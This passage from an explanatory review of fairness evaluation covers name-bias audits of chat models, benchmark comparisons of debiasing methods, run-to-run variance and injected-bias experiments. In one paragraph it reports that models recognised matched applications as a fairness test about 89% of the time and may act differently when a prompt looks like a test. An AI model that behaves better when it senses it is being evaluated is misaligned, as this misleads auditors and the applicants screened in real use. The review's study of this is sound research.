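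| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 chat models | 12, invented | Name | Hiring, one of three fields | Minimal, three question formats | Rating, yes or no, ranking | Nobody, reliably |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 chat models | 2,484, public collection | Name, pronouns, memberships, wording | No vacancy | Two recruiter roles | Salary estimate | Men |

Only Wilson and Caliskan found a general preference for white names in 2024, and only they used embedding models. This doesn't show that embedding models favour white applicants and chat models don't, because their study also differs from the rest in almost every other column of the table, and several of those differences can reverse the result even when the model stays the same.

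The choice of names changed the results within a single study. The main experiment used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black names, to mirror the American population. The tests were then repeated with the same models, résumés and advertisements, but with white names about as common as the Black ones. Black names now did better in 14 of 27 tests and white names in 6. Both sets of names are valid, since the first is closer to the names that real applicants have and the second separates race from how often a name appears in a model's training text.

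The outcome measure could matter as well. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank four copies of one application under names from four races, all five ranked them as tied every time. Embedding models almost never produce ties, because two names rarely get exactly the same similarity score, and a difference in the fourth decimal place is enough to rank one copy ahead. Some of the difference between embedding and chat models could therefore come from using rankings rather than ratings.

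GPT-3.5 appears in four of the seven studies, with conflicting results. Gaebler and colleagues and An and colleagues found that it scored women higher than men, while Gao and colleagues found that it advanced men more often, and Keita and colleagues found that it gave the male versions higher salaries. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which might explain part of the contradiction. Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, and Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies of a single version, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither. That disagreement must come from the test material, the method or chance.

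None of the seven studies includes both embedding models and chat models. To attribute the results to the type of model, researchers would need a crossed experiment, as with face recognition networks, in which both types rank the same résumés under the same names for the same jobs. They would also need more than one family of embedding models, since all three in the 2024 study descend from Mistral-7B.

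### What counts as another dataset

In a résumé audit, the test data consist of everything the model reads. Changing any of the résumés, names, jobs or prompt wordings therefore creates a new dataset, whereas with a census table, a new dataset means data about other people.

Changing the résumés can change the result even for one model. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with copies that had no name. A fast version of Gemini gave an underqualified résumé a lower score when it had either a man's or a woman's name, while a fast version of Claude gave a well-qualified one a higher score. The way a test indicates race or sex also matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of indicating a user's race or sex to a model, including dialect and explicit statements. In 32.4% of cases for race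 and 22.6% for gender, the result from a single kind of signal differed from the majority result on which group came out ahead.

By the same logic, thousands of résumés read with one prompt are still one test condition. Suppose the gap varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, and from résumé to résumé with a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$. If a study reads each of $n$ résumés with each of $P$ prompts, the standard error of its average gap is roughly

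$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}}$$

If $\sigma_p$ is 4 points and $\sigma_r$ is 40 points (invented values), the standard error with one prompt and 100 résumés is 5.7 points. With one prompt and 10,000 résumés, it is still 4.0, because the first term doesn't shrink with more résumés. With ten prompts and 1,000 résumés, it falls to 1.8, using the same number of model requests as the second case. The same reasoning applies to a study with few names or a single job.

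Published intervals usually leave out the variation between prompts. Gao and colleagues resampled job postings to calculate an interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the race gap of GPT-3.5, so it describes how the gap would vary with other postings and the same prompt. Karvonen and Marks moved the gaps of other models by 6 points or more, about ten times the width of that interval, just by adding a company description to the prompt.

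Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the earlier requests and asked what their purpose was, the models described a set of matched applications as a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to testing and to gender. A plain paired test might therefore show smaller gaps than the same model would produce when screening real applicants.

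Employers who want to know how a screening model treats names should therefore run the paired test with their own prompt, company description and job advertisements, and repeat it when any of these change. A model that passed the test with another company's prompt was tested on a different dataset, so the result may not hold for theirs.

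## Comparisons of debiasing methods over many datasets

Researchers who propose a debiasing method usually show that it works on a few datasets. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a count in which nine in ten fairness papers use at most three datasets. Results from so few datasets may not hold on others, as the comparisons between American states and between hospitals showed. Several teams have therefore run many methods on many datasets under the same conditions.

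### Seven winners in eight scenarios

Chen and colleagues tested 17 versions of 12 debiasing methods on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and MEPS, a survey of Americans' medical care. Each dataset had one or two sensitive attributes, which gave eight scenarios. In each scenario they trained seven types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, and they repeated every experiment 50 times with new splits of the data.

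Averaged over four measures, the methods significantly narrowed the gap in 46% of cases. The share was 59% for demographic parity but only 24% for the accuracy gap. The methods significantly lowered accuracy in 66% of cases.

Making a model worse can easily narrow its gap, so Chen and colleagues compared each method with a deliberately crude one that replaces a random share of a plain model's predictions with the most common outcome. Suppose a plain model on Adult has an accuracy of 0.85 and a demographic parity gap of 0.18. Always predicting "below", the most common outcome, gives an accuracy of 0.76 and no gap, so replacing half of the predictions gives an accuracy of about 0.805 and a gap of about 0.09. A debiasing method with a gap of 0.09 is therefore better than random replacement only if its accuracy is above about 0.805.

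In 25% of runs, the methods widened the gap and lowered performance at the same time. Chance explains part of this figure, because the researchers compared single runs with the average plain model, and a method with no effect would also do worse on both in roughly a quarter of runs. Chance doesn't explain why the rate varied from 12% for reweighing to 68% for one version of calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method. The rate also depends on the measure. A method set to equalise approval rates did worse on both in 1.3% of runs when scored on approval rates and accuracy, but in 22.6% when scored on the average gap in true and false positive rates.

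To find the best method, they looked at every combination of model type, gap measure and performance measure within a scenario. These are the methods that came first most often:

| Scenario | Most frequent winner | What it changes | Combinations won | Won by Fairway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Prejudice Remover, tied with Reject Option Classification | Training; outputs | 20% | 15% |
| Adult, race | Disparate Impact Remover | Data | 46% | 9% |
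| COMPAS, sex | Optimized Pre-processing | Data | 77% | 20% |
| COMPAS, race | Fairway | Data and training | 66% | 66% |
| German Credit, sex | Meta Fair Classifier | Training | 63% | 61% |
| German Credit, age | Meta Fair Classifier | Training | 67% | 25% |
| Bank Marketing, age | Calibrated Equalized Odds | Outputs | 57% | 22% |
| MEPS, race | Reject Option Classification | Outputs | 39% | 18% |

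Seven methods each won at least one combination. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then tunes the model for fairness and performance together, did best overall, winning 30% of all combinations. Optimized Pre-processing won 77% and 48% of the combinations on COMPAS but none on Adult or German Credit, so a team that tested it only on COMPAS could have reported a major advance.

Even 30% overstates the top method's success, because the rules allow ties. All methods that improved both the gap and performance share first place. On German Credit by sex, the winning shares add up to about 400%, so around four methods tied in a typical combination. Those wins also depend on the dataset's faulty sex labels.

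*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Software Fairness*, an earlier preprint of the same work that covered only three types of model, reported 29% for the best method and 37% for failures. The failure figure includes methods that narrowed the gap but reduced performance too much, as well as those that did worse on both fairness and performance.

### FairGround's 5,440 models

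Five datasets are still few, and all five are widely used in the field. *Bias Begins with Data* presents FairGround, a corpus of 44 datasets. The paper evaluates seven debiasing methods and a plain logistic regression in 136 scenarios, with five random seeds and splits each, which gives 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models. For datasets with up to three sensitive attributes, it also tests pairs of attributes, such as sex and age. Because some methods accept only two groups, it merges the groups in every dataset into a majority and a minority.

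Each version of a dataset is a separate entry in the corpus, which has four versions of Bank Marketing, four of the German loans, three of COMPAS and ten from folktables. The 44 entries come from 22 sources, three of them artificial. This is still several times more than in earlier comparisons, but the 136 scenarios amount to far fewer than 136 independent tests.

For each model they calculated two performance measures, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) and the F1 score, and two gaps, demographic parity and what they call equalized odds. Their formula for equalized odds covers only true positive rates, so it is the equal opportunity gap. They then subtracted the plain model's value on each measure from the debiased model's.

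Many of these differences were 0.01 or less in either direction, so the method had almost no effect. The paper shows this group as a large bar in a chart but gives no percentage. Among the larger changes, narrower gaps often came with lower performance.

Rankings varied by scenario, and no method was consistently best. Three methods tended to rank well: adversarial debiasing, a grid search over reweighted training problems, and Learning Fair Representations, which recodes records to hide group membership. Learning Fair Representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model because training didn't converge or nearly all labels became the same. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Learning Fair Representations significantly narrowed gaps in 71% of their cases, more than any other method, but caused a large loss of performance in 89%, so ranking methods by gap alone would favor it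 despite these failures.

The choice of datasets also determines which methods can look good. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the three most common datasets, three of the seven methods never had the smallest gap on either measure. Over the whole corpus, each of the seven had the smallest equal opportunity gap at least once. Some of these results must be luck, since a method included in 136 comparisons has many chances to come first.

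### Guessing the sensitive attribute from the other columns

If rankings depend on the dataset, it would help to know which dataset properties matter. FairGround computed 27 properties per scenario, including the number of rows, the share of missing values and the difference in base rates. For each method, it trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict from these properties how much the method would change the gap. It then checked which properties most affected the forest's predictions.

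For every method, an important property of the dataset was how well another random forest could predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining columns. The difference in base rates was critical for some methods and negligible for others. Adversarial debiasing depended less than the other methods on how easy the attribute was to predict, and more on the mix of column types, such as the share with yes-or-no values.

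A short derivation shows why this property should matter. Take a model that doesn't see an applicant's sex and approves a share $p_m$ of men and $p_w$ of women. One could use its approvals as guesses that the applicant is a man. Guesses of this kind have an AUROC of $(1 + p_m - p_w)/2$, which can't exceed the AUROC $A$ of the best possible guesser with the same columns. Therefore

$$|p_m - p_w| \le 2A - 1$$

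If the columns predict sex only weakly, with $A = 0.55$, no such model can have a demographic parity gap above 0.10, so a debiasing method has little to remove. With $A = 0.90$, the gap can be as large as 0.80. The information about sex is then often spread over many columns, so deleting the sex column changes little.

The forests' importance scores don't show the direction of a property's effect on the result, and they come from scenarios that often share a dataset. A developer needs a forecast for a table unlike those in the corpus, and the scores are weak evidence that a forest could provide one.

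### Choosing datasets on which methods disagree

Few teams can train thousands of models, so FairGround includes an algorithm that picks a small set of scenarios. It looks for scenarios in which the methods behave as differently as possible, because two datasets on which every method does equally well or badly provide the same information.

1. For each scenario, list the changes that the seven methods made to the four measures.
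2. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the lists of every pair of scenarios.
3. Start the collection with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others, and discard the remaining scenarios from the same dataset.
4. For every scenario $j$ that is left, calculate its average correlation with the collection $C$ so far:

$$\bar r_{jC} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} r_{ij}$$

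5. Add the scenario with the lowest average, and again discard the others from its dataset.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the collection has a chosen number of scenarios, or until no remaining scenario has an average below a chosen limit.

Take four invented scenarios from different datasets with these correlations:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Q | −0.4 | | 0.5 | −0.2 |
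| R | −0.3 | 0.5 | | 0 |
| S | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | |

The algorithm picks P first because it has the lowest average (−0.2), then Q, which has −0.4 with P. R also has a low value with P (−0.3), but it resembles Q, so its average with the two is +0.10. The algorithm therefore picks S third, with an average of −0.05. It then stops because R's average with all three is +0.07, above the limit of zero.

With the number set to five, the algorithm chose public health insurance by race, heart disease by sex, American mortgage applications by sex and race, New York police stops by sex, race and age, and employment by race. It did not choose Adult, COMPAS or German Credit. With a limit of zero instead, it chose 22 scenarios.

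Those 22 datasets come from only 12 sources. Six are folktables tasks, three are versions of COMPAS, and three are versions of the same 1,000 German loans. The rule against repeating a dataset doesn't prevent this, because each version counts as a separate dataset. Versions of the same loans could have passed the limit because the methods ranked differently on them, which would point to coding choices or chance, or because low correlations with the rest of the collection pulled the average down even though the versions resembled each other.

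A large number of scenarios can't all strongly contradict one another, however they are chosen. For $n$ scenarios, the average correlation over all pairs is at least $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.25 for five scenarios and about −0.05 for 22. In a larger collection, "behaving differently" can therefore mean little more than being uncorrelated.

Noise can also produce unrelated results. If no method has much effect in a scenario, chance decides the order of the changes and the resulting list correlates with no other, so the algorithm will tend to favour that scenario. Small datasets are especially at risk, and the heart disease data, the second choice, cover 303 patients. Comparing each scenario's list across random seeds would expose the problem, because a list that changes substantially from seed to seed can't be used to distinguish between methods.

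The collection is best used to find where a new method fails. It would give a poor estimate of how often the method works in ordinary use, because the algorithm selected the scenarios for their disagreement.

### When every method gets its own tuning

Most comparisons run all methods with the same training settings, which may suit some methods better than others. HSIC, a penalty on any statistical dependence between the model's output and the sensitive attribute, ranked best in a 2023 benchmark of methods that act during training. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran that benchmark's code with several batch sizes (the number of records a model processes at once), learning rates and network shapes.

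On Adult, other methods matched HSIC under some settings and occasionally beat it. With a large batch and a high learning rate, most of the strong methods did not finish learning, while two weaker ones based on adversarial training gave good results. HSIC was also not the clear winner on COMPAS and German Credit. Ganesh and colleagues suggest this is because HSIC estimates dependence from pairs of records within a batch, and the benchmark used small batches for small datasets, which left few pairs to estimate from. Most of the benchmark's datasets were large, so this weakness did not show in the pooled ranking.

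They then kept the best models each method produced under any setting. All seven methods were competitive on German Credit, and three were competitive on Adult. The differences in the original ranking came partly from the settings.

Part of the convergence may be luck, however, because the search also covered random seeds, and nearly every method has a few lucky runs. A cleaner design would choose settings on one part of the data and report the average of new runs on another.

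In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned the plain model as carefully as the debiasing methods. They compared 13 methods on seven image datasets and tuned each method separately on each dataset, which took over 10,000 GPU hours. From the plain models they trained, they chose the one whose accuracy for the two groups came closest to the best that any plain model reached for each group. They then tested whether a debiased model could beat it without making either group worse off.

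Most methods didn't reliably help both groups. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer, seemed to help both groups on all seven datasets when Tan and colleagues chose its settings on validation images. On test images from the same datasets, it helped both groups on only two. A team can therefore overestimate a method through its choice of settings alone, even without switching to a new dataset.

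The statistical test was weak, though. It is the same rank test that Zong and colleagues used for medical images. With seven datasets and 13 entries in the ranking, two methods' average ranks must differ by almost seven places for the difference to be significant.

RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts to the training images, was the most consistent method, although it wasn't designed to reduce bias. It raised accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets, on validation and test images alike. Tan and colleagues describe this as a consistent gain in parity, but the accuracy gap narrowed on only two of the seven datasets, because the better-off group often gained more. The results are better evidence that RandAugment harms neither group than that it reduces bias.

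### An easy dataset and a recommendation that didn't travel

One of the seven datasets, Waterbirds, contains no people. It shows land and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds, and the "groups" are the backgrounds. Ten of the 13 methods were more accurate than the plain model on Waterbirds, compared with two on CelebA, where the task is to recognise wavy hair and the groups are women and men. Tan and colleagues conclude that tests on Waterbirds can make methods look more effective than they are for people.

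*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) compared 13 methods on three datasets and also found that none was best overall. Results varied so much between datasets and attributes that many of the methods appear to overfit to particular datasets. The study still recommends pre-processing methods, most of which rebalance the training images, as the strongest type. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, however, resampling images to balance the groups narrowed the accuracy gap on only one of seven datasets. The two studies measured the gap differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

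Large vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, might avoid these problems because their makers train them on far more varied images. Tan and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025, without further training. These are the accuracy gaps in percentage points:

| | CelebA (wavy hair, by sex) | UTKFace (sex, by race) | FairFace (ethnicity, by sex) | Facet (visible face, by sex) |
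|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model trained on the dataset | 6.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 20.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.6 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 3.8 |

LLaVA has the widest gap in the table on CelebA and the narrowest on Facet. On CelebA it also answered only 45% of the questions correctly, worse than guessing, so that gap is hard to interpret. But the ranking of Qwen and Gemma also reverses, with Gemma much better than Qwen on Facet and much worse on FairFace.

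Larger models weren't reliably fairer. Averaged over datasets, LLaVA's gap grew from 3.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 5.7 at 13 billion and 7.3 at 34 billion, while its accuracy rose slightly. Gemma's gap fell from 10.5 points at the smallest size to 2.1 at the middle one, then rose to 3.2. The differences between model families were generally larger than the gains from size. These families are older than the models in use at the end of 2026.

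### Sixteen runs from the same seed

Some of the movement in all these rankings comes from training. Many researchers try to remove it by fixing the random seed, so that every run starts from the same network and sees the records in the same order, but the runs can still differ. A graphics processor splits a calculation into parts that finish in an unpredictable order, and because computers round at every step, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. These differences grow over thousands of training steps.

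In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues measured how much bias results vary between identical training runs. They trained 22 debiasing techniques and five plain models on four image datasets, 16 times each, with the seed, data and settings fixed. For one technique, the demographic parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. For another, a related measure of unequal approval was 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another, on either side of the 20% threshold used in a US legal case.

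Their clearest example concerns bias amplification, which measures how far a model exaggerates an association between a group and a label in the training data. The technique was gradient reversal, a form of adversarial debiasing. The test images came from CIFAR-10S, a set of small colour and grey pictures of animals and vehicles, so the groups weren't people here either.

| Bias amplification | Plain model | Gradient reversal |
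|---|---|---|
| One possible pair of runs | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| Average of 16 runs | 7.4% | 8.7% |

A researcher with only that pair of runs would report that gradient reversal reduces bias, but on average gradient reversal increased bias, and the difference was statistically significant. The 16 runs with gradient reversal had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the run with 6.1% was two standard deviations below their average, which a researcher who trains once can't know.

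Comparing one run of each model could also have given the wrong answer in 14 of the 154 comparisons between a debiasing technique and its plain model. In those, the debiased model had the larger gap on average, but at least one of its runs had a smaller gap than one of the plain model's. Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning and found that 11 reported more than one training run.

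A standard rule gives the number of runs that a comparison needs. If the results of each method vary with a standard deviation of $s$, then to detect a true difference of $d$ four times out of five, one needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

runs per method. Taking 1.3 points for both $s$ and $d$, as in the example, gives 16 runs. Half the difference would take 64. Five runs, the number in FairGround and in the image benchmark of Tan and colleagues, can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations. This applies within one scenario. Averages over many scenarios are more precise, but they hide interactions.

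Averages over runs also hide what happens to individuals. Cooper and colleagues showed with COMPAS that equally valid models can split evenly over one defendant. Ganesh and colleagues asked how often this happens with debiased models. Among models of similar accuracy, they counted the share of people who got different predictions from different models:

| | Plain model | Seven debiasing methods |
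|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 15% | 15–26% |
| Adult | 17% | 28–47% |
| German Credit | 55% | 55–87% |
| COMPAS | 93% | 92–100% |

These shares depend on how many models one compares, since each additional model can only add disagreements. Within a row, though, debiasing rarely reduced the disagreement and often raised it. On Adult, every method raised it by at least 11 percentage points. Even when a model has a small gap, two people with similar records may get different results because of the choice of training run.

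### Whose results change

Although the size of a method's effect and its rank vary a great deal, one pattern did recur. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked at each group's own results instead of the difference between them. They applied eight debiasing methods to the same eight scenarios as the 2022 comparison, with four types of model and 20 runs each, which makes 256 tests. In each scenario they called one group privileged (men on Adult, for example). The table counts the significant changes:

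| | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, privileged group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| Approval rate, other group | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| True positive rate, privileged group | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| True positive rate, other group | 142 | 103 | 11 |
| False positive rate, privileged group | 17 | 122 | 117 |
| False positive rate, other group | 156 | 93 | 7 |

All eight methods lowered the privileged group's approval rate more often than they raised it, and raised the other group's more often than they lowered it. With reweighing, for example, the average approval rate fell from 48.9% to 44.6% for the privileged group and rose from 34.8% to 38.5% for the other, so the gap shrank from 14.1 points to 6.1.

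Earlier studies of images and text reported levelling down, in which the gap between groups shrinks because performance falls for every group, and falls most for the group that had been doing best. *Software Fairness Dilemma* contrasts this with the results on tabular data, which it presents as a transfer of performance from one group to the other.

Part of that contrast probably comes from what the studies measured. If a method keeps the total number of approvals roughly constant, as many do, one group can gain only the approvals that the other loses. Accuracy, however, can fall for everyone. In the table, the other group's true and false positive rates rise together, as happens when a lender lowers the cutoff for a group without getting better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. The 2022 comparison found lower accuracy in 66% of cases on the same five datasets, so tables may also show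 levelling down if one looks at each group's accuracy.

The recurrence is also narrower than 256 tests suggest, because all of them use those five datasets. It shows that the direction of the change doesn't depend much on the method or the type of model, but it hasn't been tested on the other 17 or so sources in FairGround. Testing it there would need no new training if the predictions of FairGround's models for each group are available.

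Chen, Li and colleagues also tried to avoid the transfer between groups. They applied MirrorFair, the most recent of their eight methods, only to the group that was doing worse and kept the plain model for the privileged group. The worse-off group kept its gains, the privileged group lost nothing, and accuracy stayed about the same. The overall approval rate was on average one percentage point higher than with MirrorFair applied to everyone. A lender could perhaps afford one more loan per hundred applicants, but an employer with ten vacancies can't hire an eleventh person, so the transfer would return.

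## Experiments that put a known bias into the data

A debiasing method could score well on all 44 datasets in FairGround and still treat people wrongly in every one. Nearly all the results so far come from scoring models against recorded outcomes. If the institutions that kept the records all treated one group worse, models score better on each new dataset by repeating that mistake, and adding datasets makes the wrong answer look better supported.

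### A mistake that every dataset shares

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 are truly qualified. The records are right about group A, but they list 100 of the 400 qualified applicants in group B as unqualified. One model reproduces the records exactly, and another finds everyone who is truly qualified.

| | Model that copies the records | Model that finds the truth |
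|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, judged by the records | 100% | 95% |
| Gap in true positive rates, judged by the records | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in false positive rates, judged by the records | 0 | 14 points |
| Gap in approval rates | 10 points | 0 |
| Accuracy, judged by the truth | 95% | 100% |
| Gap in true positive rates, judged by the truth | 25 points | 0 |

Someone with only the records will probably prefer the first model. The second has equal approval rates but seems five points less accurate. It also violates equalized odds, because it approves 100 of the 700 people in group B who are recorded as unqualified. The only warning is the first model's unequal approval rates, which would be the same if group B really had just 300 qualified people.

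Testing on ten more datasets with the same fault would give the same result. COMPAS has such a fault because it records arrests rather than crimes. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes another case, an American health-care algorithm that used patients' costs to estimate their needs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Cost data from another region with the same spending pattern would have seemed to confirm the model.

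Researchers can treat a dataset as correct, add a known bias to a copy, train on that copy, and test on the original, so they know what a good method should recover. *FairSelect* (2026), for example, uses artificial clinical datasets, each built around one source of bias, to check whether a method corrects the bias it is meant to correct.

### Wrong outcomes and missing people

Favier and colleagues define the two most common distortions precisely. Label bias keeps everyone in the dataset but changes some outcomes, with a probability that depends only on a person's group and true outcome. Suppose it turns a share $f$ of group B's positive outcomes into negative ones. For a person with characteristics $x$, the chance of a positive outcome in the dataset ($P_D$) is then lower than the true chance ($P$):

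$$P_D(Y=1 \mid x, B) = (1-f)\,P(Y=1 \mid x, B)$$

A model that approves people whose recorded chance is above 50% therefore approves people in group B only if their true chance is above $0.5/(1-f)$. This threshold is 62.5% when $f = 0.2$, and when $f$ is 0.5 or more, the model approves nobody in group B.

Selection bias leaves the outcomes alone but includes some people more often than others. If $k_1$ and $k_0$ are the chances that a positive and a negative case from group B end up in the dataset, then

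$$\frac{P_D(Y=1 \mid x, B)}{P_D(Y=0 \mid x, B)} = \frac{k_1}{k_0}\cdot\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x, B)}{P(Y=0 \mid x, B)}$$

The difference matters for methods that equalise approval rates. Label bias doesn't change who is in the data, so a model's approval rates are the same in the data as in the real population. If the groups truly have equal base rates, equalising approval rates is the right target.

Equal approval rates in the biased data are the wrong target under selection bias. Suppose the dataset contains everyone from the example, with correct outcomes, except that half of the 400 qualified people in group B are missing. Group B now has 200 qualified people out of 800, so a model that approves exactly the qualified people approves 25% of group B and 40% of group A. Raising group B's rate to 40% means also approving 120 unqualified people. In the full population, the adjusted model would approve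 all 400 qualified people in group B and 120 unqualified ones, which is 52% of group B compared with 40% of group A.

This explains the results of a 2019 simulation by Wick and colleagues. Debiasing methods that enforced equal approval rates on the biased data recovered well from label bias but overcorrected under selection bias. A version that measured the approval gap on an unbiased sample of people whose outcomes were unknown performed steadily under both. A developer who can't get correct outcome data may therefore still gain a lot from a representative sample of people.

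Selection bias is common. The Dutch tax administration used a risk model when it wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and the model's data relied heavily on tips from the public. Favier and colleagues find it plausible that people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens for the same offence. Loan records also have selection bias, because they leave out refused applicants. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes the usual correction, which weights each person by one divided by their chance of selection. An approved applicant who had a 2% chance of approval therefore counts 50 times, and a few such people can dominate the result.

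Researchers also select their test data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* tested eight debiasing methods based on language models on 512 records from Adult, drawn either at random or balanced by group and income. The average demographic parity gap was 138% larger with random samples than with balanced ones, and the equal opportunity gap was 50% larger. Balancing removes the difference in base rates between groups, which explains the change in the demographic parity gap. The change in the equal opportunity gap is probably mostly chance, since a random sample of this size has only about 19 high-earning women.

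### Students as a fair world

The most detailed experiment of this type is by Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They looked for real datasets in which the sexes had nearly equal outcomes, and treated these as the fair world:

| Dataset | People | Positive outcome | Group to disadvantage | Its shortfall in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | Passing a Portuguese course at school | Boys (41%) | 5.7 points |
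| StudentBalanced | 532 | The same, after removing some girls who passed | Boys (50%) | 0 |
| OULADstem | 7,040 | Passing an online science course | Men (82%) | 2.5 points |
| OULADsocial | 7,632 | Passing an online social science course | Men (12%) | 2.6 points |

The two large datasets come from one collection of online course records, so the four have only two sources. For label bias, the researchers lowered the score behind the outcome:

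$$S_b = S - \beta \cdot A \cdot \text{scale} + N$$

Here $S$ is the true score, $A$ is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, the scale is half the range of scores, and $N$ is a little random noise. If grades run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10, a strength of $\beta = 0.3$ takes three points off every boy's grade, so a boy with 12 fails.

They also tried three kinds of selection bias. Random selection removes members of the disadvantaged group regardless of their results. Self-selection mostly removes those with low scores, as when less qualified women don't apply for a job but men with the same qualifications do. Malicious selection removes successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other, as someone might do to make the disadvantaged group look worse. They applied each bias at ten strengths from 0 to 0.9. They then trained three types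 of model, with and without eight versions of debiasing methods, and tested each on the distorted and the original data.

Label bias did by far the most damage to plain models. Random selection had almost no effect on the large datasets, because the remaining men were still typical of all men. The other two kinds of selection did little harm on those datasets except at extreme strengths. They became harmful when the researchers deleted the most informative columns, which made the models rely more on sex.

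The ranking of the methods depended on the test data. With label bias added to OULADstem, three methods, including the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, looked good on the distorted test data but lost a lot of accuracy on the original data. Two versions of reject option classification, which changes a model's least certain predictions, looked poor on the distorted data but were the best on the original. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) reports a similar reversal among five ways of choosing which new records to collect. The one with the smallest accuracy gap on the recorded labels had the largest gap when the researchers measured accuracy against what the labels were supposed to represent.

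Which method helped depended on the bias:

| Method | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helped, but could hurt at high strengths | Close to the fair result | Close to the fair result |
| Massaging (flips borderline training outcomes until the groups' rates match) | Helped moderately | Added a large gap | Overcorrected, mainly on the larger data |
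| Deleting the sex column | Helped, unless most people were affected | Helped | Helped |
| Reject option, aiming at equal approval rates | Best at medium and high strengths | Added a gap | Overcorrected |
| Reject option, aiming at equal error rates | Narrowed gaps, with mixed effects on accuracy | Added a gap | Depended on the data |
| Hardt and colleagues' post-processing | Sometimes narrowed gaps, usually at a cost in accuracy | The same | The same |
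| Calibrated equalized odds | Didn't help | Didn't help | Made things worse |

Under self-selection, the weakest boys are missing from the data, so the remaining boys look better than the girls. Massaging and reject option classification fail here because they can only move outcomes in favour of the group that the researcher has named as disadvantaged, so they push the boys' already inflated pass rate higher.

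Legast and colleagues conclude that fairness and accuracy do not trade off when the test data are fair, since several methods improved both. This conclusion depends on the data they started with, in which base rates are nearly equal. When base rates differ, as on Adult, equalizing approval rates lowers accuracy even if the records are flawless. Deleting the sex column also worked well partly because sex hardly affected the true outcomes.

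### How much bias it takes

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, distorted the training data of seven well-known datasets and left the test data alone. Their models never saw the sensitive attribute. The table gives the equal opportunity gap for five scenarios, next to the AUROC with which a classifier could guess the attribute from the other columns:

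| Scenario | AUROC for guessing the attribute | Gap, no added bias | Disadvantaged group removed from training | 20% of its positive outcomes flipped | All of them flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
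| Folktables employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

On Adult, flipping the outcomes of a fifth of the high-earning women did as much harm as deleting every woman from the training data. When the other columns identify the group well, the model learns a stricter standard for one group, as the formula for the approval bar predicts. On COMPAS and the employment data, the other columns don't separate the groups well enough, so the flipped outcomes lower the true positive rate for both groups and the gap between them stays small.

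Ceccon and colleagues argue that it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data even when label bias is mild. Their evidence is thin. Leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight scenarios, but the improvement was larger than the spread between repeated runs in only one of them.

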